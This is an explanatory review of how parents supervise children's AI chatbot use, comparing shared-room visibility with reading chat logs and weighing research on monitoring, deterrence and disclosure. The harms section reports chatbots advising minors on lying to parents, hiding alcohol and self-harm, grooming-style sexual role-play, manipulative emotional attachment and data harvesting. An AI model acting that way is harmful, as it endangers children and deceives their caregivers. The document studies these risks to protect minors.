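# Ambient Visibility and Active Monitoring in the Supervision of Minors' AI Use

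## Chatbots, their risks to minors and the ways parents supervise media

Parents can supervise a child's use of AI chatbots through ambient visibility or active monitoring. Ambient visibility means that a parent can see or hear the child's AI use because of where, when or on what device it happens, without seeking out records. For example, a 13-year-old might type to a chatbot on the family laptop at the kitchen table while a parent cooks nearby. Active monitoring means deliberately checking a child's AI use, by reading chats or through software, summaries or alerts. If the 13-year-old uses the chatbot on a phone in bed with the door shut, software on the phone can send a parent reports.

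Both approaches leave gaps. A parent who notices a child using a chatbot in the kitchen learns nothing about use at midnight, and monitoring software reports only on the phone where it is installed. Parents also set limits, talk with their children about chatbots, or use one with them. Researchers call all of these practices parental mediation.

### Companions and assistants

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce fitting replies from enormous amounts of text. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and carry out tasks. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance; Character.AI and Replika are the usual examples. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey report from the US nonprofit Common Sense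 Media, described companions to teenagers as "like digital friends or characters" and told them that ChatGPT or Claude could also count if they used it that way.

That last clause matters because the underlying technology is the same. A child can ask an assistant about fractions or about a quarrel with a friend, and it will reply to either in the same friendly tone. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share rose from 29% at ages 9 to 12 to 48% at 16 and 17. They most often named ChatGPT as their main AI. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that about one in five young people ask chatbots for mental health advice, up from about one in eight a year earlier.

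*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* divides chatbots into companion platforms and general-assistant platforms, as some researchers do. In *Risks and Consequences of Children’s Use of Social AI*, the paediatrician Jenny Radesky and her co-authors Bragg and Hiniker instead use one term, "social AI", for any online tool that answers through a large language model and has an interface that imitates human social behaviour. Their definition covers a search chatbot that opens with "Sure thing!" and a tool that displays three bubbling dots to suggest someone is typing. This broader definition is probably more useful to parents, who can't tell from an app's name whether a child is doing homework with it or confiding in it.

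### How many minors use them

The best record of what children do, as opposed to what they tell a survey, comes from Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*. They analysed device data from 6,488 US children aged 4 to 17, covering September 2024 to April 2025, and counted a child as a user after at least a minute of typing into a generative AI app. Nearly a third (31.9%) qualified. The shares rise steeply with age:

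| Age | Used a generative AI app at any time | Used one on a weekday, 3 pm to 10 pm | Used one between 10 pm and 4 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 5.6% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 8–9 | 9.4% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| 10–12 | 20.5% | 16.3% | 7.2% |
| 13–14 | 42.0% | 34.2% | 16.4% |
| 15–17 | 50.4% | 39.9% | 22.2% |

Most of these children barely used the apps. The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day on them, or about eleven seconds. The mean was higher, at 2.37 minutes, because a few children spent far longer, in one case nearly three hours a day. The night-time figures are the most relevant to supervision, since few parents are watching then. More than a fifth of the oldest group had typed to an AI app during those hours.

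The sample is unusual for this subject because every child in it was already under a form of active monitoring. The data came from Aura, a commercial app that parents buy to monitor their children's devices, and five of the eight authors worked for the company. The method missed chatbots used in a web browser and anything a child spoke aloud, and Maheux and colleagues expect their figures to be too low.

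Surveys do give higher numbers. Robb and Mann surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. They found that 72% had tried an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. A third used companions for social purposes such as conversation practice, emotional support, role-play, friendship or romance.

The 72% figure is hard to reconcile with the device data. Seven of the 17 most popular apps that Maheux and colleagues recorded are marketed as companions, and their user counts total 423 children, which double-counts any child who used two. Even if all of them were teenagers, they would make up about one teenager in eight. Some of the difference must come from use in browsers, and some from teenagers who use ChatGPT as a companion. Some may also come from confusion. Robb told Education Week (2025) that respondents might have mixed up companions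 with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large. The 33% who reported social uses is the safer figure to rely on.

In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, as had 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew survey that found a broadly similar figure of 64% among US teenagers. Among AI users aged 9 to 12 in the Common Sense survey, 64% used it on a phone, tablet or computer of their own, 47% used one from school, and 37% used one that the family shared. Among those aged 16 and 17, 94% used it on their own device. Even before adolescence, then, most children who use AI do not use it on a shared family device, and parents may not see what they do on a school device at all.

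### The harms at issue

Public concern in the United States grew after the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become emotionally attached to an AI companion. Radesky and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Pediatrics* in May 2026, sort the dangers into five groups under the acronym DOSAD.

The D stands for data harvesting. Children tell chatbots things about their health, sexuality and insecurities that they fear a person would judge, and some platforms use conversations to target advertising. Security breaches could also expose those conversations.

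Another risk is that children trust chatbots too much. Young children readily believe that objects have minds. In one study of voice assistants cited by Radesky and colleagues, 65% of children aged 6 to 10 believed an assistant could be a friend, and 41% believed they could trust it with a secret. A child who trusts a chatbot is more likely to follow its advice, and in recorded cases chatbots have given advice on lying to parents, hiding the smell of alcohol, and self-harm. A milder but more common form of overtrust occurs in schoolwork, when students let chatbots do thinking they need to practise themselves.

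Sexual interactions include role-play in which the chatbot acts like a groomer. Attachment and manipulation refers to chatbots that exploit a child's tendency to bond with caregivers and peers by saying things like "I understand you". It also covers the risk that companies then charge for continued access to the "friend". The last D is dependence through compulsive use, which Radesky and colleagues think is most likely among lonely teenagers and those drawn to immersive fantasy. A chatbot is always available and nearly always agreeable, so a teenager who relies on it gets less practice with people who are sometimes unavailable or disagree.

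The framework is preliminary, as Radesky and colleagues say. Much of the evidence behind it consists of case reports and journalists' investigations, and some of the studies are about voice assistants, human groomers or adult users of ChatGPT rather than minors' use of chatbots. Surveys do show that unpleasant experiences are not rare. Among the companion users Robb and Mann surveyed, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, and 24% had shared personal information with one. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 17% of chatbot users reported a reply they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of those users told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

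These harms also differ in how easily a parent watching the chat would notice them. A parent can see a sexual exchange in a single evening's chat. Attachment builds over weeks, and on any given evening it may look like friendly conversation. A parent cannot tell from the chat whether a company is using it for advertising.

### From television to chatbots

*Exploring Families' Use and Mediation of Generative AI* (Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard list of parental mediation strategies to a 1999 study of television by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues, which distinguished three. Restrictive mediation limits when, where, how long or for what purpose a child may use a medium. Active mediation, which the 1999 study called instructive, means talking with the child about the medium. Co-use originally meant watching television together, but with chatbots it means that parent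 and child take part in the same AI conversation.

Monitoring was missing from that list, probably because a television in the living room left parents little to check afterwards. Internet use leaves browser histories and inboxes, and by 2014 researchers who measured how parents managed young children's internet use had added supervision as a separate strategy. One group of researchers argued in 2014 that parents could hardly monitor phones, because their makers meant them to be private, but in 2022 another group found that monitoring phones was common. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, also includes participatory learning, a strategy from 2011 that gives more weight to the child's own part in family media use.

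Zhang and colleagues carried this framework over to generative AI. They re-analysed interviews with 12 US families, each with a child between 8 and 18 and a ChatGPT account that the family shared. The interviews took place over Zoom and lasted 45 to 90 minutes, with parents and children together. In nine of the families the participating children were aged 8 to 12, younger than the minimum age of 13 that many such platforms set. The researchers coded the transcripts by theme and matched what parents described to four strategies:

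- Instructive mediation, in three families: discussing rules for ChatGPT or how generative AI works.
- Restrictive mediation, in six: the child had to ask permission, for example.
- Co-use, in nine: writing stories together, checking maths homework, or giving ChatGPT a hand of cards so that a parent and child could play a three-player game.
- Supervision, in five: watching or checking the child's use.

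The remaining family had no strategy for ChatGPT, though the parent occasionally checked the son's device for messages from strangers. "I trust him. I don't trust other people," the parent explained. Others reasoned similarly. Eight of the twelve families trusted generative AI more than other technologies and media, and one parent saw little privacy risk because the child was "not actually talking to a person". Watching for danger from other people is sensible on social media, but it misses most of the DOSAD list.

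Zhang and colleagues drew six family profiles from the same interviews: skeptical, cautious, hands-on, together, trusting and independent. The profiles differ in how much control parents exert over the child's ChatGPT use, how far the family trusts ChatGPT's safeguards and information, and how often parent and child use it together. The sample of twelve families is too small to show how common each profile is, so the profiles only illustrate the range.

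Zhang and colleagues' supervision category mixes ambient visibility with active monitoring, so even the closest study of the subject does not allow a comparison of the two. Three of the category's five families had the children use ChatGPT on a shared device. In the fourth, a parent looked at the child's conversations afterward, which is active monitoring. In the fifth, parents screened the children's questions before anyone typed them in, which is both a check and a restriction. In another family, parent and daughter read each other's chat history "for fun", but Zhang and colleagues classed that family under co-use alone.

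The paper acknowledges other limits. The study recruited families who already shared an account, so parents already had some visibility into their children's use. The parents were also better educated than average and comfortable with technology. Children could not have revealed a secret in the interviews without a parent hearing it. The interviews took place when ChatGPT had no parental controls.

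*What Parents Can See* calls the Zhang study the only one to apply mediation theory to generative AI in families. This slightly overstates the case, because Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which parents used instruction, restriction and co-use. *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care* describes five kinds of control used by parents of young children: control over the presence of AI at home, the interface, exposure, screens and content. One parent in that study preferred a smart speaker because it had no screen. The parent wanted to limit screen time, but a smart speaker also lets others in the room hear its answers.

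### Active mediation is not active monitoring

Active mediation, unlike active monitoring, is conversation. A parent who asks what a chatbot is good for, or explains that it can be wrong, is doing active mediation, even if they never see a message. A parent who reads the chat log every Sunday and says nothing is doing active monitoring. The questionnaire in *Not all digital media use is equal* measures active mediation with the item "I talk to my child about the benefits and harms of using digital media" and supervision with "I check my child's usage history after they use digital media". *How parental mediation affects adolescents’ problematic smartphone use* likewise separates talk, restriction and the checking of emails and websites.

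Studies do not always analyse different forms of parental supervision separately. *Not all digital media use is equal* combines answers on restriction, talk, checking and co-use into one score for "parental involvement". A parent who talks a great deal but never checks can therefore get the same score as one who checks constantly but never talks. Even if the score predicts an outcome, it cannot show which approach parents should follow.

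### Reading the evidence

Most research on supervision is cross-sectional, meaning it surveys people at a single point in time and looks for correlations. The 2026 Common Sense Media survey found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. According to the report, this cannot show whether AI makes children lonely, lonely children turn to AI, or something else causes both.

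The problem is worse with supervision because parents react to what they see, so a child's trouble can lead to monitoring. This is called reverse causation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 children are in some trouble with a chatbot, and 60% of their parents start reading their chats, compared with 20% of the other parents. If the reading has no effect, a survey will find that 60 of the 240 monitored children (25%) are in trouble, compared with 40 of the 760 unmonitored children (about 5%). If the reading instead gets 20 of those 60 children out of trouble, the monitored group's rate will still be 17%, about three times that of the unmonitored group, and monitoring will look harmful even though it helped.

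Age can bias comparisons of shared and private devices in the other direction. Older teenagers are more likely than younger children to have AI on their own device and to take personal problems to it. Researchers who didn't account for age would attribute some of the difference between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old to the shared device.

Longitudinal surveys, which question the same children more than once, can test whether monitoring in one year is associated with more or less trouble the next among children who started out alike. They can also test whether trouble comes before monitoring. *Parental mediation profiles across six European countries* uses this design, with three waves of questions about the internet. It measures rules, supportive talk and monitoring separately, but uses only one question for monitoring. Repeated surveys still cannot rule out that an outside event, such as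 a divorce or a change of school, affected both the child's behaviour and the parent's.

A randomised trial assigns participants to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI researchers with 981 participants, who used ChatGPT by text or by one of two voices. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial cannot show that the extra hours caused the loneliness.

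Few longitudinal or experimental studies have yet examined minors' use of chatbots. *Family-school autonomy support for children’s responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (Fan, Li and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 46 studies on AI and learning. Of these, 26 were cross-sectional, four followed people over two or more waves, and two were experiments. Only eight included anyone under 18, and only four measured anything that families did. Most of the evidence on supervision therefore comes from research on television, the internet and phones, and few studies have tested whether it applies to chatbots.

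## How supervision can protect a child: knowledge, deterrence and disclosure

Suppose a 13-year-old wants a chatbot to help her hide her drinking from her parents. Supervision could protect her in three ways. A parent might see the exchange and step in (knowledge). She might decide not to ask the chatbot because a parent could see the question (deterrence). Or talking with her father about what she uses AI for might prompt her to tell him about the drinking (disclosure).

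A parent has to look at a child's chats to learn anything from them. Deterrence requires only that the child believes a parent might look, and disclosure requires a child who is willing to talk. The choice between having a child use AI in a shared room and reading the chat logs therefore depends partly on whether knowledge, deterrence or disclosure protects the child most.

*Theory for How Parental Monitoring Changes Youth Behavior* divides the routes further into nine mechanisms. Some involve expected or actual punishment. Others let parents steer a teenager away from bad influences, including media, or strengthen the bond between parent and teenager so that the teenager talks more and gets more support. Researchers have tested these ideas almost entirely on delinquency, drinking and drug use, so applying the results to chatbots is an inference.

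### What the early studies measured

By the 1990s many studies had linked close parental monitoring with less delinquency, and television advertisements urged parents to monitor. But as Tilton-Weaver and Marshall explain in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, the studies rarely measured anything parents did. Researchers defined monitoring as keeping track of a child, but measured it by asking teenagers how much their parents "REALLY know" about where they went and what they did. A mother whose son told her everything would get a high monitoring score even if she never checked on him.

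In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) distinguished what parents know from how they learn it. They asked 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents about three sources of knowledge: what the child disclosed, how often parents asked questions (solicitation), and whether parents required the child to report plans and whereabouts (control). Most of what parents knew came from disclosure. Disclosure was also the source most closely linked to low delinquency, measured by both general rule-breaking and contact with the police. The results held for girls and boys, for children's and parents' answers, and for children with and without behaviour problems. Stattin and Kerr concluded that surveillance was not the best advice to give parents.

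Kerr and Stattin's second paper of 2000 supported this reinterpretation. Brown and Bakken (2010) recount that parents' questions and control were associated with worse adjustment, a result that many researchers found hard to believe. Adolescents' poor adjustment could have led parents to question and control them more. In a report for Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, Kerr and Stattin noted that virtually all earlier studies had assumed that parents' behaviour shaped adolescents' behaviour and not the other way round.

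Disclosure may likewise be a result of good behaviour as well as a cause of it, because a teenager who has done nothing wrong risks little by being open. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, only one item on Stattin and Kerr's disclosure scale measured whether adolescents were willing to tell. The others could also count answers that a parent had to extract.

The finding may also not carry over to chatbots. The Swedish teenagers were out with friends, and often the only person who might tell a parent what happened was the child. A chatbot can leave a word-for-word record, and a parent with access to it could learn a great deal that the child never disclosed. This was much harder for the parents of a 14-year-old in 2000. But a parent without access still depends on what the child chooses to tell.

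### How much of the effect runs through knowledge

After 2000, many researchers began to treat monitoring as one of several ways for parents to acquire knowledge, and a rather poor one. Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge*, accept that parents learn most from what their children disclose, but reject the assumption that monitoring can help only by informing the parent.

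Researchers usually test that assumption with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between monitoring and an outcome is accounted for by knowledge. Aks and colleagues searched for studies that had done this using a proper measure of parents' actions. They found three, containing 16 tests, and report that knowledge accounted for between 6% and 34% of the association.

The best of the three is by Lippold, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Unpacking the Effect of Parental Monitoring on Early Adolescent Problem Behavior*. They followed 780 rural American families and measured monitoring in the autumn of sixth grade, mothers' knowledge the following spring, and substance use two years after that. The calculation needs three numbers:

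- *a* = 0.29. For each extra point on the monitoring scale, mothers scored 0.29 points higher on knowledge.
- *b* = −0.12. For each extra point of knowledge, substance use was 0.12 points lower among families with the same level of monitoring.
- *c′* = −0.20. For each extra point of monitoring, substance use was 0.20 points lower among families with the same level of knowledge.

The part that passes through knowledge is *a* times *b*, or 0.29 × −0.12 = −0.0348. The whole association is that product plus *c′*, or −0.2348. The share carried by knowledge is then

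*ab* / (*c′* + *ab*) = −0.0348 / −0.2348 ≈ 0.148,

or about 15%. For delinquency the same formula gives 34%. If these numbers measured causes, some 85% of monitoring's effect on substance use would come from something other than what mothers knew.

The three coefficients may not measure causes. An easy-going child might be pleasant to keep track of, open with her mother and uninterested in drugs, and all three would then reflect her temperament. Lippold and colleagues measured the variables in the right order, but that does not remove the problem, and the other two studies took some or all of their measurements at the same time. The share also depends on how well the questionnaire measured knowledge. If random error in the answers had halved *b*, the true share would be nearer 30%, because the formula counts whatever the questionnaire missed as part of the direct path.

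The range of 6% to 34% is even less reliable. Only five of the 16 tests produced a percentage, and three of those came from a cross-sectional study of 206 low-income families and concerned parents' general involvement. In that study, parents who asked more questions knew hardly any more than those who asked fewer. The 6% also looks like a mistake. For involvement and antisocial behaviour, Aks and colleagues list coefficients of 0.18, −0.36 and −0.10 and a share of 6%, but their formula gives 39% with those coefficients. Correcting it would make the range 8% to 39%, which still leaves most of the association unexplained by knowledge.

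The remaining study, which Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler published in 2004 as a reply to Stattin and Kerr, complicates the argument more. They reanalysed a large survey of American high-school students, relabelled its old monitoring measure as knowledge, and added a measure of how hard parents tried to find out about their children's lives. Parents who tried harder knew more, and students with better-informed parents used fewer drugs. But among students whose parents knew equally much, those whose parents tried harder to find out used more drugs (*c′* = +0.14). Aks and colleagues count this as evidence that monitoring does something besides inform. It may, but a positive coefficient isn't evidence that monitoring protects children. More likely, parents had started asking because they suspected drug use.

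### A tracker that nobody opens

Aks and colleagues use the example of a location tracker to illustrate how monitoring could also affect a teenager's behavior, even when the parent learns nothing from it. A parent turns on a phone feature that shows where the teenager is but never opens the app. The teenager may still stay away from places where trouble is likely because they know the parent could look.

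Being watched and knowing that one could be watched can each occur without the other. A parent who secretly reads a child's chats every night doesn't deter the child, who is unaware of the reading. If the parent instead tells the child that the chat history is open to the family but never reads it, the child may be deterred, but the parent won't learn what the chats contain.

Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Parental Monitoring Reduce Adolescent Substance Use*, used a survey of 4,503 Americans aged 11 to 15 to test whether monitoring works by catching teenagers or by deterring them. Parents who monitored more were no more likely to know when their child had used alcohol or drugs, as they should have been if monitoring works by catching teenagers. The odds ratios ran from 0.79 to 0.93, where 1 would mean no difference, and none was statistically significant. The researchers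 also asked teenagers about times when they had planned to use something, or had the chance, but held back because their parents got in the way or would have found out. If they had gone ahead every time, there would have been 1.4 times as many users.

This is the most direct evidence for deterrence, though it rests on teenagers' accounts of what they would otherwise have done. The question also combined deterrence with physical prevention, since a parent who gets in the way has prevented the act but may not have deterred anyone. The survey's measure again mixed monitoring with knowledge. Pelham also co-wrote the paper by Aks and colleagues, so the argument for deterrence and its main test come from overlapping teams.

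Even if deterrence works for drinking, it probably works for only some of the risks of chatbots. A teenager knows that her parents would object to vodka or sexual role-play. But she may see nothing wrong with trusting a chatbot's medical advice or growing attached to a character, in which case she would have no reason to hide it or hold back. Deterrence could also suppress useful questions, since a child who expects her mother to read the chat may not ask about her body or her low mood.

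### Do changes in supervision precede changes in behaviour?

No study has randomly assigned families to more or less monitoring, as Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Parental Knowledge/Monitoring and Adolescent Substance Use*. Doing so would be difficult and ethically awkward. Trials of parent training come closest, and *Evaluating longitudinal relationships between parental monitoring and substance use* (Alexander, Freis and colleagues, 2023) cites small to moderate reductions in substance use from such programmes. But the programmes teach both closer monitoring and warmer ways of dealing with a child, so their success can't be credited to monitoring alone.

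The 2023 study by Pelham and colleagues used the pandemic as a partial substitute for an experiment. School closures and working from home changed how much parents saw of their children, for reasons that often had little to do with the children themselves. The researchers surveyed 8,780 Americans aged 10 to 16 up to seven times in a year and compared each child with the same child a few weeks earlier, so stable differences between children, such as temperament or their parents' education, can't explain the results. When children reported a fall in their parents' knowledge and monitoring, those who had not been using alcohol or drugs were 18% more likely to start reporting use. When children reported a rise, those who had been using were 6% more likely to stop.

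These effects are small. Only 3% to 4% of the children reported any use in a given survey, so an 18% increase amounts to less than one child in a hundred. The results also do not show which change came first between two surveys. A boy who starts drinking may stop telling his parents where he goes, in which case the drinking would reduce their knowledge. The four questions covered whether parents knew where the child was, whether the child could reach them, how often they talked about the day's plans and how often they ate dinner together. None was about checking up on anyone. If the result applies to either form of supervision, it probably applies more to ambient visibility than to reading records.

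Alexander and colleagues found no such link over time. They followed 670 twins, aged 14 to 17 at the start, for up to two years, using a phone app to ask about alcohol and cannabis use roughly once a week and about parental knowledge every two months. At the start, twins with better-informed parents used less alcohol and cannabis (correlations between −0.24 and −0.29). But twins whose parents' knowledge fell faster did not increase their use significantly faster. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the relationship may not be causal in the middle and late teens. For instance, a heritable trait such as self-control could make a teenager both more open with parents and less likely to drink, though the study found no clear evidence of such genetic confounding.

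Age may account for part of the disagreement. The twins averaged about 16 when they joined, while the children in the pandemic study were about 12, and earlier research suggests that the link between monitoring and substance use weakens with age. The studies also looked at different timescales, one at changes over weeks and the other at trends over two years. On present evidence, a protective effect is more plausible at 12 than at 17, but it is unlikely to be large at either age.

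### Whether questions lead children to tell more

If disclosure matters most, parents need to know whether they can encourage it, most obviously by asking. Children tell more in families where parents ask more, but that could simply mean that some families are more talkative. A better test is to follow the same family over time and check whether the child tells more after a parent has asked more than usual.

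*Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* (Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog, 2019) applied this test to 1,515 Swedish adolescents, surveyed each year from about age 13 to about 15 or 16. When parents asked more than usual one year, their children disclosed more than usual the next, a modest standardised effect of about 0.17. More disclosure was also followed by more questions (about 0.12), so each seems to raise or lower the other. Rules requiring permission or information had no effect on disclosure, although stricter rules preceded slightly less delinquency.

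More disclosure by children led to less delinquency, with an effect of −0.18 over the first year and −0.16 over the second, but more questions from parents did not. Questions might help indirectly by prompting disclosure, but that effect would be close to zero, since multiplying the effect of questions on disclosure (0.17) by the effect of disclosure on delinquency (−0.16) gives about −0.03. Delinquency also led to less disclosure a year later, so parents may hear less from the children they most need to hear from.

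Other within-family studies give weaker support. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe two in which mothers' questions and children's disclosure rose at the same time. Only one of the two also tested for a delayed effect, and it found none.

Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control as Predictors*, disagree with the Swedish result on their main measure. They followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries, including Sweden, the United States, Kenya and Jordan, at ages 13, 15 and 16. Their model compared children with one another, controlling for how much each had disclosed before. Parents' questions did not predict later disclosure, and most earlier longitudinal studies they cite found the same. The pattern did not differ between more individualistic and more collectivistic countries.

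The result changed without two of the five disclosure items, which were about keeping secrets. Parents' questions when the child was 13 then predicted more disclosure at 15 (0.11), and questions at 15 predicted more at 16 (0.09). One reading is that a parent's interest leads a child to say more about ordinary daily life without making the child any less likely to hide something. That would be discouraging for a parent worried about a secret AI companion.

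Timing probably matters too. Selçuk and colleagues point to a diary study and a study with weekly surveys in which adolescents told their parents more when the parents asked. Asking may well prompt a child to share something that day but have no detectable effect a year or two later. Adolescents also respond better when they don't find the question intrusive, and some hide more when they do. Lippold and colleagues similarly found that mothers' efforts to monitor gave them more knowledge in families with a warm relationship.

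Parents' questions may help in ways that studies of delinquency miss. In *The Role of the Family's Emotional Climate*, a longitudinal study of Swedish adolescents, more parental questions predicted slightly fewer emotional problems later (−0.09). Several risks of chatbots, including attachment and compulsive use by lonely teenagers, look more like emotional problems than delinquency. Some evidence also suggests that questions matter more when parents see less. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall cite an American study of early adolescents in which mothers' questions preceded a drop in delinquency among those who spent a lot of time unsupervised. A child using a chatbot alone on a private phone is similarly unsupervised.

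### What each route predicts for shared rooms and chat logs

The routes lead to different expectations about the two forms of supervision:

| Route | Chatbot use in a shared room | Parent reads the chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Protects when the parent notices something and acts on it; does nothing for use elsewhere | Protects more the more closely the parent reads, including use at night, even if the child is unaware of it |
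| Deterrence | Protects as long as someone might look, even if nobody does; the child may wait for privacy | Protects only if the child knows the parent can read the logs; how often the parent reads matters little |
| Disclosure | Protects if being together leads the child to mention what the chatbot said | Protects if the parent raises what the logs contain and the child then says more; may backfire if the child feels spied on |

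The predictions differ most when a parent reads the logs secretly. If supervision protects a child by informing the parent, the parent loses nothing through secrecy and may gain, because a child who doesn't know about the reading has no reason to delete anything. If it works by deterrence, secret reading is useless until the parent finds something. Reading that the child knows about can both inform the parent and deter the child, but it also gives the child a reason to open another account.

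In a shared room, a father who cooks with his back to the screen offers almost no protection through knowledge, and would do better to glance over now and then, but his presence may be enough for deterrence. Lippold and colleagues give a small reason not to rely on presence alone. Adult supervision of the sixth-graders in their study was unrelated both to what mothers knew and to later problem behaviour, though the measure did not concern a child at a screen.

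An experiment could test whether deterrence explains how supervision protects children who use chatbots. Researchers could give one group of parents access to their child's chat history and tell the child, but ask the parents not to open it. A second group would have the same access and read the chats every week, again with the child's knowledge. A third group would have no access. If children in the first two groups ran into equal amounts of trouble, and less than children in the third, deterrence would explain the benefit. If only the children whose parents read the chats did better, the benefit would have to come from what the parents learned or from the conversations that followed.

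## Ambient visibility: using chatbots in shared rooms

Ambient visibility requires three conditions. A parent can see or hear the child using the chatbot, the child knows this, and the parent does not go looking for a record. The first condition lets the parent learn something, the second gives the child a reason to hold back, and the third distinguishes ambient visibility from active monitoring. A father who sees his daughter chatting to a cartoon boyfriend as he walks through the living room is not actively monitoring her, but he would be if he picked up her phone that night and scrolled through the chat.

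A parent and child can share a room without co-use, as when a mother reads a novel at the other end of the sofa. Covert watching, for example through a half-open door, fails the second condition because the child does not know about it.

A house rule such as "no phones upstairs" is restrictive mediation. It can produce ambient visibility, but only when someone else is home, and a family in a one-room flat has visibility without any rule. The rule can also protect a child in other ways. A child whose phone spends the night in the kitchen may sleep longer and chat less, even if nobody would have looked at the screen. Few surveys separate these effects, and some make them even harder to distinguish. For example, the Dutch study *Predicting Adolescents' Problematic Social Media Use From Profiles of Internet-Specific Parenting Practices* uses a scale that pools bedroom and dinner-table rules with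 time limits.

### Five test cases

| Situation | What a parent at home can perceive | Ambient visibility? |
|---|---|---|
| A typed chat on a phone on the sofa | That the child is typing, and for how long, but rarely the words | Weak |
| A voice chat through headphones | The child's half of the conversation | Partial |
| A question to a smart speaker in the kitchen | Both halves | Yes |
| A chat on a school laptop in a bedroom | Nothing while the door is shut | No |
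| A chat on an account the family shares | Nothing at the time, unless the parent is also in the room | Only by accident |

The phone on the sofa is the hardest case. From two metres away, a parent can see that the child is using a phone but can't tell whether the child is typing to a classmate, a search engine or an AI companion. The parent can read the chat only by sitting close, though the possibility of a parent leaning over could be enough to deter the child.

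When a child wearing headphones talks to a chatbot, a parent in the room can still hear the child's side of the conversation. A parent who overhears "no, I can't tell my mum that" learns more than one who watches the child type silently for an hour. But a child who wants privacy can type instead.

The shared account is awkward because it leaves a record that a parent may come across by accident. Chatbot apps commonly list past conversations by title, so a mother who opens the family account to ask for a recipe may see that someone has been asking about diet pills. She hasn't sought this out, but opening the conversation would be active monitoring.

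### The computer in the family room

The advice to keep a child's screen where the family can see it is about as old as home internet access. Magid's 1994 booklet for the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, *Child Safety on the Information Highway*, suggested that parents consider putting the computer in a family room instead of the child's bedroom. It also described heavy use late at night as a possible sign of trouble.

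A year later, Magid explained the reasoning in a column for the Los Angeles Times (1995). Magid wrote that parents did not have to stand over a child's shoulder, because children are "far less likely to do something they know is wrong" when relatives are walking in and out. This argument relies on deterrence, and Magid offered no data for it. It fits the worries of 1995, such as pornography and secret meetings with strangers, better than attachment to a chatbot, which a child may not think is wrong.

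The FBI's *A Parent's Guide to Internet Safety* repeated the advice and gave the further reason that a sex offender finds it much harder to communicate with a child when a parent or someone else at home can see the screen. The guide listed a child who switches off the monitor when a parent walks in as a warning sign, so a parent might learn something even without seeing what was on the screen. The FBI also told parents to keep access to the child's account, check the child's e-mail at random and be open about doing so, and it reminded them that children went online at school, in libraries and at friends' houses.

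Some of this reasoning applies poorly to chatbots. The FBI considered evenings the most dangerous time because most offenders had jobs and went online after work. A chatbot is available at any hour, including the afternoon before a parent gets home.

Families seem to have followed the advice, or at least arranged their homes in line with it. In Pew Research Center's *Teens and Technology* (2005), almost three-quarters of American teenagers who went online at home did so on a computer in an open family area, compared with 70% in 2000. The share did not vary much with age. Nine in ten shared the computer with relatives. Yet 64% of teenagers thought that teenagers did things online they would not want their parents to know about. That question was about teenagers in general, so it doesn't show how many of those with a computer in a family area were hiding something. Many also had other places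 to go online, since 74% of online teenagers had done so at the home of a friend or relative and 54% at a library.

Personal accounts from the period suggest that some teenagers found the arrangement helpful. For *Watching Over the Web*, an article in a Brigham Young University magazine, Wilcox asked 1,500 Latter-day Saint teenagers how their parents helped them avoid problems online. One described a computer in the dining area, where everybody walked past it. Another family had fitted the study with windowed doors, so the screen stayed visible when the door was closed. But having parents nearby was not always enough. One girl said her parents usually let the children use the computer only when they were at home, yet her brother still looked at pornography, which their parents discovered by going through the files. These accounts come from religious teenagers who approved of the practices,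 and Wilcox did not compare their families with families who did something else.

### What phones changed

The family-room rule was weakening before most teenagers had smartphones. Pew found in 2005 that homes with wireless internet were more likely to have the family computer in a private space. By 2013, Pew's Mary Madden described a move from "shared desktops in the home to always-on connections" that teenagers carried all day (NetFamilyNews, 2013). Of the teenagers with a computer at home, 71% still shared it. NetFamilyNews suggested that this was probably the main reason they had taken to mobile devices, which they didn't have to share. If that is right, sharing a computer led teenagers to move some of the use it was meant to expose onto their phones.

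In 1995, a parent could put a heavy desktop computer in a shared room, and the child's use of it would stay visible. A phone is portable, so the parent has to make its use visible again every evening, usually through a rule that the child may resent. The screen is also smaller, and the child can tilt it away. Nearly all 16- and 17-year-olds who use AI now do so on their own device, whereas in 2005 older teenagers were about as likely as younger ones to use a computer in an open room.

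Experts still give a version of this advice. In an article from Texas A&M University (2026), a specialist named Kahn tells parents to keep devices out of bedrooms and the dining room, and to use technology in public areas such as the living room. The stated aims are conversation, healthy sleep and letting parents set an example. They do not include the FBI's reason, that a visible screen deters offenders.

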